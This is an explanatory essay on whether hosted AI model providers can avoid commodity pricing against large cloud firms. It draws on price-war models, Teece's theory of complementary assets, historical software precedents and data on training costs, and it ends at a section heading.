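# Can hosted AI services be differentiated from the commodity offerings of large cloud firms?

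## What does a hosted AI service sell, and when is it a commodity?

A hosted AI service sells access to a language model over the internet. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write software. The model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer's software sends text to it and gets text back through an application programming interface, or API. Businesses build these services into their products and pay according to how much text they send and receive.

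Hosted AI services in their present form date from June 2020, when OpenAI opened an API to its model GPT-3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the large cloud firms, now sell access to language models too. They rent out computing power of every kind, can afford to train models comparable to OpenAI's, and already have cloud contracts with many businesses that OpenAI wants as customers. People have argued since the summer of 2020 about whether a provider without its own cloud can offer anything that buyers will pay extra for.

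### From a request to a bill

OpenAI (2020) described its interface as "text in, text out" in its launch post. A customer's program sends the provider a passage of text, called the prompt. The provider's machines split the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and feed them to the model. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the computation until the answer is complete, then sends the answer to the customer. Providers charge for both input and output tokens, now usually at a higher rate for output.

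GPT-3 could be sold this way because one model could do many tasks. Before it, a company that wanted accurate language processing built a separate model for each task, with its own design and data. GPT-3's customers put a few examples of the task in the prompt instead, which didn't change the model, so the same copy could serve everybody. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2020) that customers needed "no machine learning expertise".

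The first price list, for OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in September 2020. According to TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, $100 a month bought 2 million tokens, with extra tokens at 8 cents per thousand, and $400 a month bought 10 million, with extra tokens at 6 cents per thousand. OpenAI equated 2 million tokens with about 3,000 pages of text, so a 500-word page cost about four cents at the 6-cent rate. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that by October 2026 average prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy tokens from many models, had fallen to $0.52 per million tokens for closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can run, and $0.084 for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. At the closed-model average, the same page costs about a thirtieth of a cent, and the model writing it is far better than GPT-3 was.

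A developer must train a model before anyone can use it. Training is the computation that sets the model's weights, the learned numbers (175 billion in GPT-3) that determine its answers. The developer pays for training before the first sale, and the cost doesn't depend on the number of customers. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and each token costs a little in machine time and electricity.

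TechTalks' figures for GPT-3 show a large gap between the costs of training and inference. The computing firm Lambda Labs estimated that a single training run cost $4.6 million or more. TechTalks added the trial runs a developer needs to find the right design and estimated a total of $11.5 million to $27.6 million. Renting a machine to run the finished model cost at least $87,000 a year. TechTalks reckoned that OpenAI would need "at least several dozen" customers on the $400-a-month plan to make a profit, which seems about right for inference but much too low for training. About 18 subscriptions would cover the rented machine, while repaying even $11.5 million within a year would take about 2,400, not counting the cost of the machines to serve them.

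The essay *OpenAI is a hyperscaler* (the trade's word for a large cloud firm) describes model providers as "fundamentally selling compute", meaning machine time. That is literally true of inference. But two models of the same size and design need about the same machine time per token, and buyers may value their answers very differently. The price of a token can therefore include a payment for the weights as well as one for the machine. Every seller of tokens has to charge for the machine, and the dispute is over whether any of them can keep charging for the weights too.

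### Who sells

Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, train their own models and sell access to them. Hosts, such as Together and Fireworks, download open-weight models that others have trained, run them on machines they own or rent, and sell tokens. Hosts have no training costs to recover, but they also have no weights of their own to charge for, since other hosts can download the same models.

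The three large cloud firms rent out general-purpose computing, such as storage, databases and processors by the hour. They also sell access to AI models, so their business overlaps with that of AI developers. Google trains its own frontier models, which are models at or near the best capability on sale. All three firms also resell other developers' models through cloud marketplaces, where customers can buy a model and pay for it on their ordinary cloud bill.

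A "smaller provider" is any seller, whatever its size, that owns no general-purpose cloud. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, but it counts as a smaller provider because it sells models and has no cloud business to fall back on or to bundle them with.

### Why would Google not just do the same?

On the day OpenAI launched its API, Fortune compared it with the language services that Amazon and Google were selling. A few weeks later, people began asking why Google or Amazon wouldn't train the same kind of model and sell it for less if GPT-3 found buyers.

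Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, estimated that July that training GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about the same on buildings and equipment. On those figures, a second GPT-3 would have cost any of them less than 0.1% of a year's research budget. Jones was worried about the speed of AI progress, but the figures are also relevant to OpenAI's revenue. In the discussion under the essay, the writer Gwern added that GPT-3 had cost "millions of dollars to train, but pennies to run".

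The commercial version of the argument dates from 29 July 2020 and comes from Frank Chen of the venture capital firm a16z. In Chen and Chokshi (2020), *16 Minutes on the News #37*, Sonal Chokshi suggested that a firm like Amazon might make such a model a standard part of its cloud. Chen agreed. If the product worked and demand proved real, the public cloud providers and other startups would all offer competing products, because none of them would want to leave the whole business of understanding text to OpenAI. Chen named Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu and Tencent, but did not think it would be easy for them, since one training run cost $5 million to $10 million and OpenAI had needed several. This is the clearest early statement of the problem, although Chen predicted "very healthy competition among all of the incumbents" without discussing how it would affect the price.

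In September Microsoft licensed GPT-3 from OpenAI instead of copying it, a route that neither Chen nor Jones had described. OpenAI (2020) announced the licence and kept selling access through its own API, which had drawn tens of thousands of applicants by then. One forum post, *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?*, asked whether the company should keep quiet about any success, in case it encouraged competitors to invest. Others expected competition from researchers rather than cloud firms. InfoQ (2020) quoted a Hacker News reader who thought the business was "bound to go nowhere" because the research community would match GPT-3 with smaller, cheaper open models within a year or so.

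In 2023 an angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous argued that AI models were becoming commodities. Every morning the investor opened three chatbots (GPT-4, Google's Bard and one from a startup called Phind), compared them and found little difference. The investor expected the price of models to fall towards the cost of answering a query, which would leave their developers with no margin. Cloud platforms would remain scarce, because a single Amazon data centre could cost over $2 billion and only a handful of firms could run such a platform. Customers would buy their models wherever their computing already was. For most startups the best way out would be a licence deal with a cloud firm, or a sale to one.

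One person's impression of three chatbots is weak evidence that models are interchangeable, and models probably differ least on a casual user's questions. But the post's two claims are independent. Prices could fall to cost without the clouds gaining much, and the clouds could win customers through convenience even if models stayed quite different.

*This is why we can't have nice things*, an essay from the summer of 2026, gives a better reason for treating models and clouds differently. Its author predicted in 2023 that AI would follow cloud computing, with a few dominant firms becoming ever harder to challenge. About a year later, the author was already arguing that spending on models, unlike spending on data centres, gives no lasting protection from competitors. A recent example is the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A rival can develop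 a model in private and post it online overnight, whereas a cloud takes land, steel, power lines and years of construction, so "nobody will ever drop a surprise cloud provider on AWS", Amazon's cloud. The evidence from Kimi K3 is limited, since it rests on Moonshot's own statement that the model equalled the leading American ones at some key tasks. The contrast still holds, because a data centre remains useful after five years, and nobody can say that with confidence about a model.

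### Better, different, or the same

A commodity is a good that buyers consider the same whoever supplies it, so they choose a supplier by price. Wheat of a given grade is the usual example, since a baker doesn't care which farm it came from. A commodity need not be simple, cheap or unimportant. Electricity and jet fuel are both commodities.

The grade matters for models as well, since the best model on sale is not interchangeable with one small enough to run on a phone. The serious case for calling models a commodity is that several sellers soon offer much the same thing at any given level of capability. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that if cheaper models trained on the output of the leading ones reach comparable performance, competition will push prices down to the cost of computing.

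A product can avoid being a commodity by being better than its rivals, which economists call vertical differentiation, or by being different from them, which they call horizontal differentiation. People in this debate often confuse the two. A service is better if every buyer would choose it over a rival at the same price, as with a model that makes fewer mistakes in everyone's code. It is different if, at the same price, some buyers would choose it and others would choose the rival. A service that runs inside Microsoft's cloud is different in this sense, because a company whose data are already there will prefer it and a company on Amazon's cloud will not. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, observed in 2026 that many large companies cared "first and foremost" about getting models on the cloud they already used, and that OpenAI suffered while Microsoft's was the only large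 cloud to offer its models.

A provider with a better product can charge a premium up to what the improvement is worth to buyers, but loses it when a rival catches up. If the product is different, the provider can keep its customers even if they don't think it is better, because a rival would have to cut its price by more than the difference is worth to them. A smaller provider whose product is neither better nor different is selling a commodity.

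### A price war in round numbers

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out what happens to sellers of a commodity in a review of a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot had assumed that firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, and he found that a few firms could keep prices above cost. Bertrand assumed that firms choose prices directly, and he found that profit disappears with only two firms in the market.

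Suppose that a smaller provider and a large cloud firm have each spent $1 billion training a model, and that buyers can't tell the two models apart. Serving a million tokens costs either firm $2. This is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Buyers want 500 trillion tokens a year, or 500 million units of a million tokens, and for simplicity they want that amount whatever the price. (These are numbers for easy arithmetic. Actual prices on OpenRouter are well below $2.)

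At $6 per million tokens, two firms that split the market equally each sell 250 million units and keep $4 per unit after the cost of serving. Each makes $1 billion, which recovers the cost of training in a year. If one firm cuts its price to $5.99, every buyer moves to it because the models are the same. It then sells 500 million units at a surplus of $3.99 each and makes almost $2 billion. The other firm is left with no sales, so its best reply is to cut its own price to $5.98.

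| Price per million tokens | Yearly surplus for each firm, sharing the market | Yearly surplus for a firm that cuts by one cent and takes it all | Years to repay $1bn if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $1,000m | $1,995m | 1 |
| $4.00 | $500m | $995m | 2 |
| $3.00 | $250m | $495m | 4 |
| $2.50 | $125m | $245m | 8 |
| $2.10 | $25m | $45m | 40 |
| $2.01 | $2.5m | nothing | 400 |

At $2.10 and above, cutting the price earns a firm nearly twice as much as sharing the market, and at $2.03 it still earns more. Prices stop falling only at $2.02, where a further cut earns no more than sharing. Each firm then clears $5 million a year and would take 200 years to recover the cost of training.

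A firm with a billion dollars to recover will still go this low, because the billion is a sunk cost, already spent whatever price the firm charges. If the rival charges $3, a firm that holds out at $6 sells nothing. Matching the rival brings in $250 million a year, and going to $2.99 brings in $495 million. Each cut makes sense when the firm makes it, but together the cuts leave the firm unable to earn back its investment. A bigger market doesn't help much. Even if cheap tokens led buyers to use ten times as many, a surplus of close to zero on each would still add up to very little.

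Both firms lose their billion dollars in this story, but the large cloud firm can afford the loss. A billion dollars was one twentieth of the yearly research budget that Jones estimated for each of the big three in 2020. The large firm may also rent storage and databases to customers who came for cheap tokens, while the smaller provider has only tokens to sell.

The price of AI has fallen like a commodity's. Nicolas reports that a million tokens at GPT-3's level of ability went from $60 in 2021 to $0.06 in 2024. The fall in price alone is weaker evidence that AI is a commodity than people assume, because the cost of serving those tokens was falling too. The gap between price and cost is better evidence. In the example, a price of $6 leaves a gross margin (the share of revenue remaining after the cost of serving customers) of 67 per cent, and a price of $2 leaves none. Nicolas cites readings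 of Anthropic's prospectus that put the company's 2026 gross margin between 65 and 85 per cent, depending on how one counts its cloud partners' fees and the computing it gives to free users. Gross margin does not show whether training has paid for itself, but these figures do show that at least one smaller provider is far from the bottom of the table, so at least one of the assumptions behind the table must be false in its case.

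### What the result depends on

The price falls to $2 only if the models are equal in quality and buyers can switch suppliers freely. A buyer who finds one model better will not switch to save a cent, and neither will one who would have to retest a product first. Whether these conditions hold varies a great deal from one customer to another.

Bertrand's result also requires either firm to have enough machines to serve the whole market. Francis Edgeworth, an economist who took up Bertrand's model soon afterwards, saw how much the result depends on this. Suppose that each firm can serve only 300 million of the 500 million units, and that buyers will pay at most $6. Once the cheaper firm is full, the remaining 200 million units have to go to the more expensive one, which can charge $6 and earn $800 million above its running costs. Neither firm will cut its price so far that it earns less than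 that, so undercutting stops at about $4.67, where selling 300 million units also earns $800 million. One firm then does better by raising its price back to $6, and the cycle starts again. Training is repaid in fifteen months at the latest, even though the models are identical and customers would switch to save a cent. A shortage of computing capacity can thus produce healthy margins that look like the result of loyalty or quality but would disappear when the shortage ended.

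The two firms could also collude without communicating. They set prices every day and can read each other's price lists. If one firm cuts its price and takes the whole market for a day before the other responds, it gains about $2.7 million. If the response is a price war down to $2, it loses $1 billion a year, so both firms may leave the price at $6. Collusion becomes less likely as the number of sellers grows, and open-weight models make it easy to become a seller.

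The example also assumes that both firms have the same cost of $2 per million tokens. If one could serve a million tokens for $1.50, it could charge $1.99, take every customer and make a profit of about $245 million a year. The other could not match that price without losing money on each sale. A large cloud firm that owns its data centres might have this kind of cost advantage over a provider that rents.

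The example also assumes that both models already exist. In the summer of 2020 only GPT-3 did, and the model it would compete with in a price war was still a prediction. Jones had expected much larger projects at Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later Jones called the essay "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that the money was there as described, but that convincing the people who controlled it had been much harder than expected.

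## Once demand is proven, can a large cloud firm simply follow?

A price war requires two finished models. A large cloud firm can wait to see whether anyone will pay for another company's model before training its own, as Frank Chen predicted in 2020.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and there is a 30 per cent chance that customers will want it. If they do, the pioneer earns $4 billion over the product's life, after running costs but before training costs. If they don't, it earns nothing. The pioneer's expected gain, meaning the average over many such bets, is 30 per cent of $4 billion, or $1.2 billion, minus the $1 billion it spends on training either way. That leaves $0.2 billion.

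A follower arrives late and earns only $2 billion from a success. But it trains its model only once demand has appeared, so it makes a profit of $1 billion in 30 per cent of cases and loses nothing in the rest. Its expected gain is $0.3 billion, more than the pioneer's, although it earns half as much from a success.

Waiting costs the follower $2 billion of earnings in the 30 per cent of cases where demand appears, or $0.6 billion on average. In the other 70 per cent, it saves the follower from wasting $1 billion, or $0.7 billion on average. Economists call the right to decide later an option, and here the option is worth slightly more than the earnings lost by waiting. If the chance of demand were above one in three, moving early would be the better choice on average.

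| Chance that demand appears | Pioneer's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$0.60bn | $0.10bn |
| 30% | $0.20bn | $0.30bn |
| 33.3% | $0.33bn | $0.33bn |
| 50% | $1.00bn | $0.50bn |
| 90% | $2.60bn | $0.90bn |

In 2020 nobody knew whether businesses would pay for a general-purpose text model, so a cautious firm could reasonably place itself in the upper rows of the table. A firm deciding today whether to train the next generation is near the bottom, where waiting forfeits about two-thirds of the expected gain. The firm still can't be sure that a given training run will produce a good model, but a rival's success only partly resolves that doubt.

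The pioneer's $4 billion may also be too high. If followers took enough business to reduce it to $3 billion, the pioneer would expect to lose $0.1 billion at the 30 per cent odds. It should then not start, and followers would have no proven demand to pursue.

### What a follower has to catch up on

The calculation assumes that the follower can produce a working model as soon as it decides to. Suppose instead that it needs an extra year to catch up, and that its $2 billion would have come in evenly over four years. It then earns $1.5 billion, and its expected gain falls to $0.15 billion, below the pioneer's. If it needs two extra years, its expected gain is zero. A latecomer loses less in a fast-growing market, because the years it misses are the ones that bring in the least money.

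Part of the delay comes from knowledge that a firm gets only by training models. In *Old Moats for New Models*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference paper, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj separate the science of language models, which any good graduate can learn, from something "more akin to craft". Experienced staff have a feel for which designs, data and settings will work, much of it learned by trial and error. The paper compares this with early genetic engineering, where the principles were public but the technique spread slowly, through long apprenticeships with the pioneers.

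Few people have that experience, and a follower can't wait until demand appears to hire them. If keeping a capable research team ready costs $0.1 billion, that expense cancels the follower's entire advantage in the example.

Reputation can help or hurt a large cloud firm. By January 2023 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had over 100 million monthly users, according to Azoulay and colleagues, and many of them had never tried another chatbot. A cloud firm's name reassures a bank's purchasing department, but the firm also has more to lose from a product that gives false answers. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, gave this as a reason for moving more slowly than a startup when staff asked about ChatGPT in December 2022. Two months later Google's chatbot, Bard, got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion of market value in a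 day.

### Why inventors lose to firms with salesmen

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a book chapter the economist David Teece revised from his 1986 article, gives the classic account of why followers so often win. It begins with the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. EMI, a British electronics and record company, developed the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and repairs that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric already sold medical equipment to them and had the engineers to copy the machine. It began taking orders in 1976 and led the market within a few years. Losses on the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel prize for the invention.

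Teece's explanation depends on how easily others can imitate the invention, given its patents, its secrets and the nature of the technology. It also depends on who owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from the invention, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. If imitation is hard, the inventor has time to build or hire these assets. If imitation is easy and other firms own specialised assets that the inventor needs, those firms can take most of the profit, or in the extreme case all of it. The inventor of an easily copied pacemaker, for example, had little bargaining power against whichever firm had the best sales force for reaching heart specialists.

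This looks bad for a model developer without a cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the data centres, the security approvals and the sales staff who already visit the customers. But Teece also says that an inventor can safely rent what it lacks if its technology is well protected and several suppliers have capacity to offer. Universal Oil Products lived for decades on designing refinery processes and licensing them to oil companies, while refining almost no oil itself. Three large clouds compete to rent out machines and to list models in their catalogues, so a developer with a good model that it keeps secret is closer to Universal Oil Products than to EMI. The comparison is weaker when machines are scarce.

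The IBM PC of 1981, Teece's own success story, contained little that was new. IBM still beat the inventors because of its name and distribution, selling more than 500,000 PCs by the end of 1984. But it licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Other manufacturers learned to build compatible machines, all of which needed Microsoft's software. Nobody could replace Microsoft as the supplier, so it took the profit, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005.

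### A forecast from 2024

In early 2024, Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's framework to generative AI. They concluded that neither patents nor secrecy would keep capable entrants out for long, but that control of complementary assets would produce "a highly concentrated market structure". They expected startups to build applications on the leaders' models, as app developers do on Apple's and Google's phones.

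Their evidence on secrecy is the leak of Llama, a model that Meta had offered to selected researchers. On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted the weights online. Improved versions appeared within weeks, and by the end of the year nearly 30 per cent of new language models from startups and universities built on Llama or its direct descendants. The leak is strong evidence of what happens when weights get out, but weaker evidence of how often they will, because Meta had been sending copies to outsiders, whereas a customer of OpenAI's API never receives the weights.

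The paper lists six complementary assets: computing, the capacity to serve models to users, expertise in safety and governance, benchmarks, training data, and improvement from user feedback. A large cloud firm has a clear head start in the first two. Three of the others (safety expertise, benchmarks and feedback) grow out of early success, as the paper points out, so they favour early entrants such as OpenAI. "Incumbent" can therefore mean either a large cloud firm or an early entrant, and the forecast of concentration does not settle which of them will prosper.

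The market has stayed concentrated at the frontier, but the newcomers have not switched to building applications. *Patience on AI*, an industry analyst's newsletter, reports that Anthropic, founded in 2021, earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second (Patience, 2026).

### How long the large firms took

Google had the least to catch up on. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all its successors, in 2017. In April 2022 they described PaLM, a model with three times as many weights as GPT-3. But Google did not open an API to PaLM until 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and 33 months after OpenAI opened its own API.

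Google's first model roughly equal to GPT-4 was Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023 and put on sale in February 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Google advertised a score of 90.0 per cent against GPT-4's 86.4, but the two models were prompted differently. With the same five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 led by 86.4 to 83.7. On that evidence, Google roughly matched GPT-4 eleven months after its release. Entering the market had taken Google three times as long. Sales of hosted models before 2023 were tiny compared with today's, so that delay probably cost Google little revenue directly, but it gave OpenAI the chance to become a household name.

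Microsoft spent most of these years selling OpenAI's models, under a contract that restricted its own large-scale training until the two companies renegotiated it in October 2025. Microsoft's first sizeable model, MAI-1-preview, came out that August and debuted thirteenth in a popular ranking based on users' votes. A year later Microsoft was much closer to OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing to train. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, before the developer turns it into a useful assistant.

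Suleyman's public statement in November was more modest. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suleyman described this as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, but OpenAI's newest models were already below 0.8, so Microsoft had come close to a model that OpenAI had already improved on.

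Microsoft's finished products compete mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises a coding model, MAI Code 2, with 98 per cent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. It also advertises 96 per cent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 per cent of the price. Buyers may still have reason to pay for Opus, because a ratio of test scores is a poor guide to value when the missing few per cent may be the hardest jobs.

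Amazon has had the most trouble. Its Titan models, announced in April 2023, were well behind GPT-4. Nova followed in December 2024, and Amazon promised to price it at least 75 per cent below the best comparable models on its cloud. Amazon then started again with a new research team. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) describes Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, as the first model from that team, which Amazon had assembled eleven months earlier.

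Ergo's ranking against rival models depends on the test. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 per cent on DeepSWE, a public set of programming tasks, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. Amazon also tested the models on programming work from its own businesses, which it considers a fairer measure because it had kept that work out of Ergo's training data. Ergo scored 65.4 on this test, behind Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8, though it beat the previous generation of both rivals' models. On the longest tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Opus scored 60.1. The public test alone would therefore overstate how far Amazon has caught up.

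Amazon lets anyone download Ergo's weights, so it has given up charging for them. According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Amazon said it did this because customers wanted a model from the company, particularly an open-weight one from an American provider. Releasing the weights also makes sense for a business that rents out machines, since cheap models increase demand for the machines.

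Meta has no general-purpose cloud, but it is the best test of what money can do. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the processors it planned to own by the end of 2024 were worth roughly $10 billion. Its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, was still a disappointment. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of a rebuilt research group. Meta announced the resulting model in *Muse Wonder* (2026) on 12 October 2026, fourteen months into what it calls a "ground-up overhaul". Patience counts Muse Wonder as Meta's first model at the frontier alongside OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's.

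Meta now has the same problem as EMI. It sells Muse Wonder through an API, but Patience points out that the company has no cloud business or corporate sales force to help sell it. Three days after the launch, Meta also gave away the weights of a smaller model, Muse Spark Open, which Patience expects to be good enough for many of the buyers that Muse Wonder needs.

### Why money was not enough

Google had the researchers and the machines in 2020 but had not decided to sell. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Shazeer's startup, Character.AI, in a deal that also brought him back. The deal shows that hesitation can be expensive and that a large firm can afford the expense.

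Once the other firms committed, they moved quickly. Meta reached the frontier fourteen months after its overhaul. Microsoft got near GPT-5.6 Sol's base within a year of its new contract, and Amazon's new team overtook the previous generation of closed models in eleven months. All three already had processors, data and experienced staff, so a company starting from nothing would need longer. Even a year is a long delay in this market, and in the four-year example it was enough to make following a worse bet than going first.

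A large cloud firm's third choice is to back the pioneer. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, a year before GPT-3. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon, which had already announced its own Titan models, committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic, and Google committed up to $2 billion. A cloud firm that rents machines to the pioneer in the example collects much of the $1 billion training budget even if the model never finds a customer. If it does, the cloud firm earns more rent and its stake in the pioneer gains value. The cloud firm can also offer its existing customers a good model immediately while it keeps developing its own.

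Large firms have bought stakes in specialist companies before. Teece mentions that IBM bought 12 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 1982 and 15 per cent of Rolm, a telephone equipment maker, in 1983, and adds that no single company has all the expertise a fast-moving industry needs. He also warns inventors that a partner may learn the technology and then compete with them. Microsoft is now doing roughly that. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that the head of the company's superintelligence team calls self-sufficiency a long-term mission.

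However, their stakes give the investors a reason not to undercut the pioneers, and neither Microsoft nor Google seems to be preparing to drive one out of business. Microsoft's share of OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion, by the estimate in the Chinese report, and taking customers from OpenAI by undercutting it would reduce that value. Patience reports that Google, which does have a frontier model, still lets its new Gemini agent hand some jobs to Anthropic's Claude.

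### What happened to the databases

Amazon offered its own versions of other companies' software long before language models, and several of those companies are doing well. *OpenAI is a hyperscaler* cites Snowflake and Datadog as companies that beat strong offerings from large cloud firms, but suggests there is probably little room for companies behind the best in each field.

Elasticsearch, a search engine for companies' own data, was the easiest to copy because its code was free for anyone to use. Amazon began selling a hosted version in October 2015 without writing an equivalent. In January 2021 Elastic, the company behind the program, changed the licence to stop cloud firms from selling new versions as a service. Amazon took the last free version and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Elastic lost its exclusive claim to the product, but its revenue grew from about $600 million in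 the year to April 2021 to nearly $1.5 billion four years later.

MongoDB, a database company, changed its licence in October 2018. Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepted the same commands as an older version of MongoDB but ran on Amazon's own software. MongoDB's shares fell by more than a tenth on the news. Its yearly revenue has since risen from under $300 million to about $2 billion. Amazon could copy the existing commands, but MongoDB decided which to add next, and its own hosted service ran on all three large clouds.

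Snowflake overtook Amazon in data warehousing with a better design, even though Amazon had a head start and the distribution of a large cloud firm. Amazon's data warehouse, Redshift, a database for analysing large amounts of business data, went on general sale in February 2013, more than two years before Snowflake's. Redshift originally kept data and processors on the same machines, so a customer who needed more of one had to buy more of both. Snowflake separated them, so customers could add processors for an hour and then stop paying for them. Amazon introduced a comparable design in December 2019, when Snowflake was already well established.

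Some of what protected these companies also protects model developers. A closed model is harder to copy than Elasticsearch was, because Amazon cannot download it. A developer can sell on several clouds, as MongoDB and Snowflake do, while a cloud firm has little interest in promoting its rivals' data centres. Cloud firms also earn money from the competitors they host. Snowflake rents machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Amazon can still make money on a customer who leaves Redshift for Snowflake.

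The comparison with MongoDB fails on two points. A database holds years of a customer's records, which are slow and risky to move, whereas a model keeps nothing essential between requests unless the customer has built more around it. MongoDB's sales could also cover the cost of the few hundred engineers it needed to keep improving its product. A frontier model needs huge amounts of computing as well, and the large cloud firms have the most of it. Cloudera fared worse than MongoDB. It sold software for processing very large data sets, which Amazon had offered as a hosted service since 2009. Cloudera merged with its main rival in 2019 as customers moved to the cloud, and private equity firms bought it two years later.

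## Does the cost of training keep rivals out?

Training costs burden a model developer, but they can also protect it from new competitors, who have to pay them too. The protection depends on how large the costs are and how easily a given rival can pay them.

### What a frontier model costs

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run using a database from the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, and a decade ago the record was under $1 million.

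Epoch AI estimated that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year across 45 frontier models. At that pace, the record cost would have risen about eighteenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers now publish too little for outsiders to estimate what their largest training runs cost.

Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million by Epoch AI's count, which includes only electricity and wear on the machines during the run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had cost more than $100 million. A company that had to buy its machines first would need far more cash. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, although the centre can train and serve many models over its life.

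The final training run is also a small part of research spending. Before it starts, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

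| Developer and period | Computing for research | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | about $500m |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose costs are especially uncertain. But the pattern explains how people can quote very different costs for the same model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Estimates of the company's total spending, mostly on machines, ran to about $1.6 billion.

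AI developers must also pay for staff and data. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, showed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025. Computing accounted for $7.33 billion, leaving more than $5 billion for salaries and everything else. Data can be expensive too. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

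Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its total research spending in those six months, including staff, was $9.74 billion, which was more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent, according to R&D World. The $1 billion in the running example is therefore a little high for a final training run and much too low for a year of frontier research.

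### How many firms can share the bill

In that example, buyers want 500 trillion tokens a year, and a firm with half the market recovers its $1 billion in a year by adding $4 to the $2 cost of serving a million tokens. A firm with a tenth of the market would have to add $20 and charge $22, and nobody will pay that for a model that is no better. If four firms split the market equally, each must add $8.

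If buyers will pay at most $6, sellers together can earn $2 billion a year above the cost of serving, which is enough to repay two firms' training costs. A third firm could enter only if all three accepted a slower return.

But if the market grows to ten times as many tokens, a firm with half of it can repay the same $1 billion at 40 cents per unit, and even a firm with a tenth of it can do so at $2.

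| Share of the market | Added to price: 500tn tokens, $1bn training | Added to price: 5,000tn tokens, $1bn training | Added to price: 5,000tn tokens, $10bn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $4 | $0.40 | $4 |
| One quarter | $8 | $0.80 | $8 |
| One tenth | $20 | $2 | $20 |

The industry is closer to the last column than to the middle one. In the last column, a market ten times larger has room for no more firms than before, whereas in the middle column a growing market lets in more and more rivals, which would be bad for established developers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026, but its costs rose too. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the final quarter of that period, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending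 has been tripling each year.

### Why the bill grows with the market

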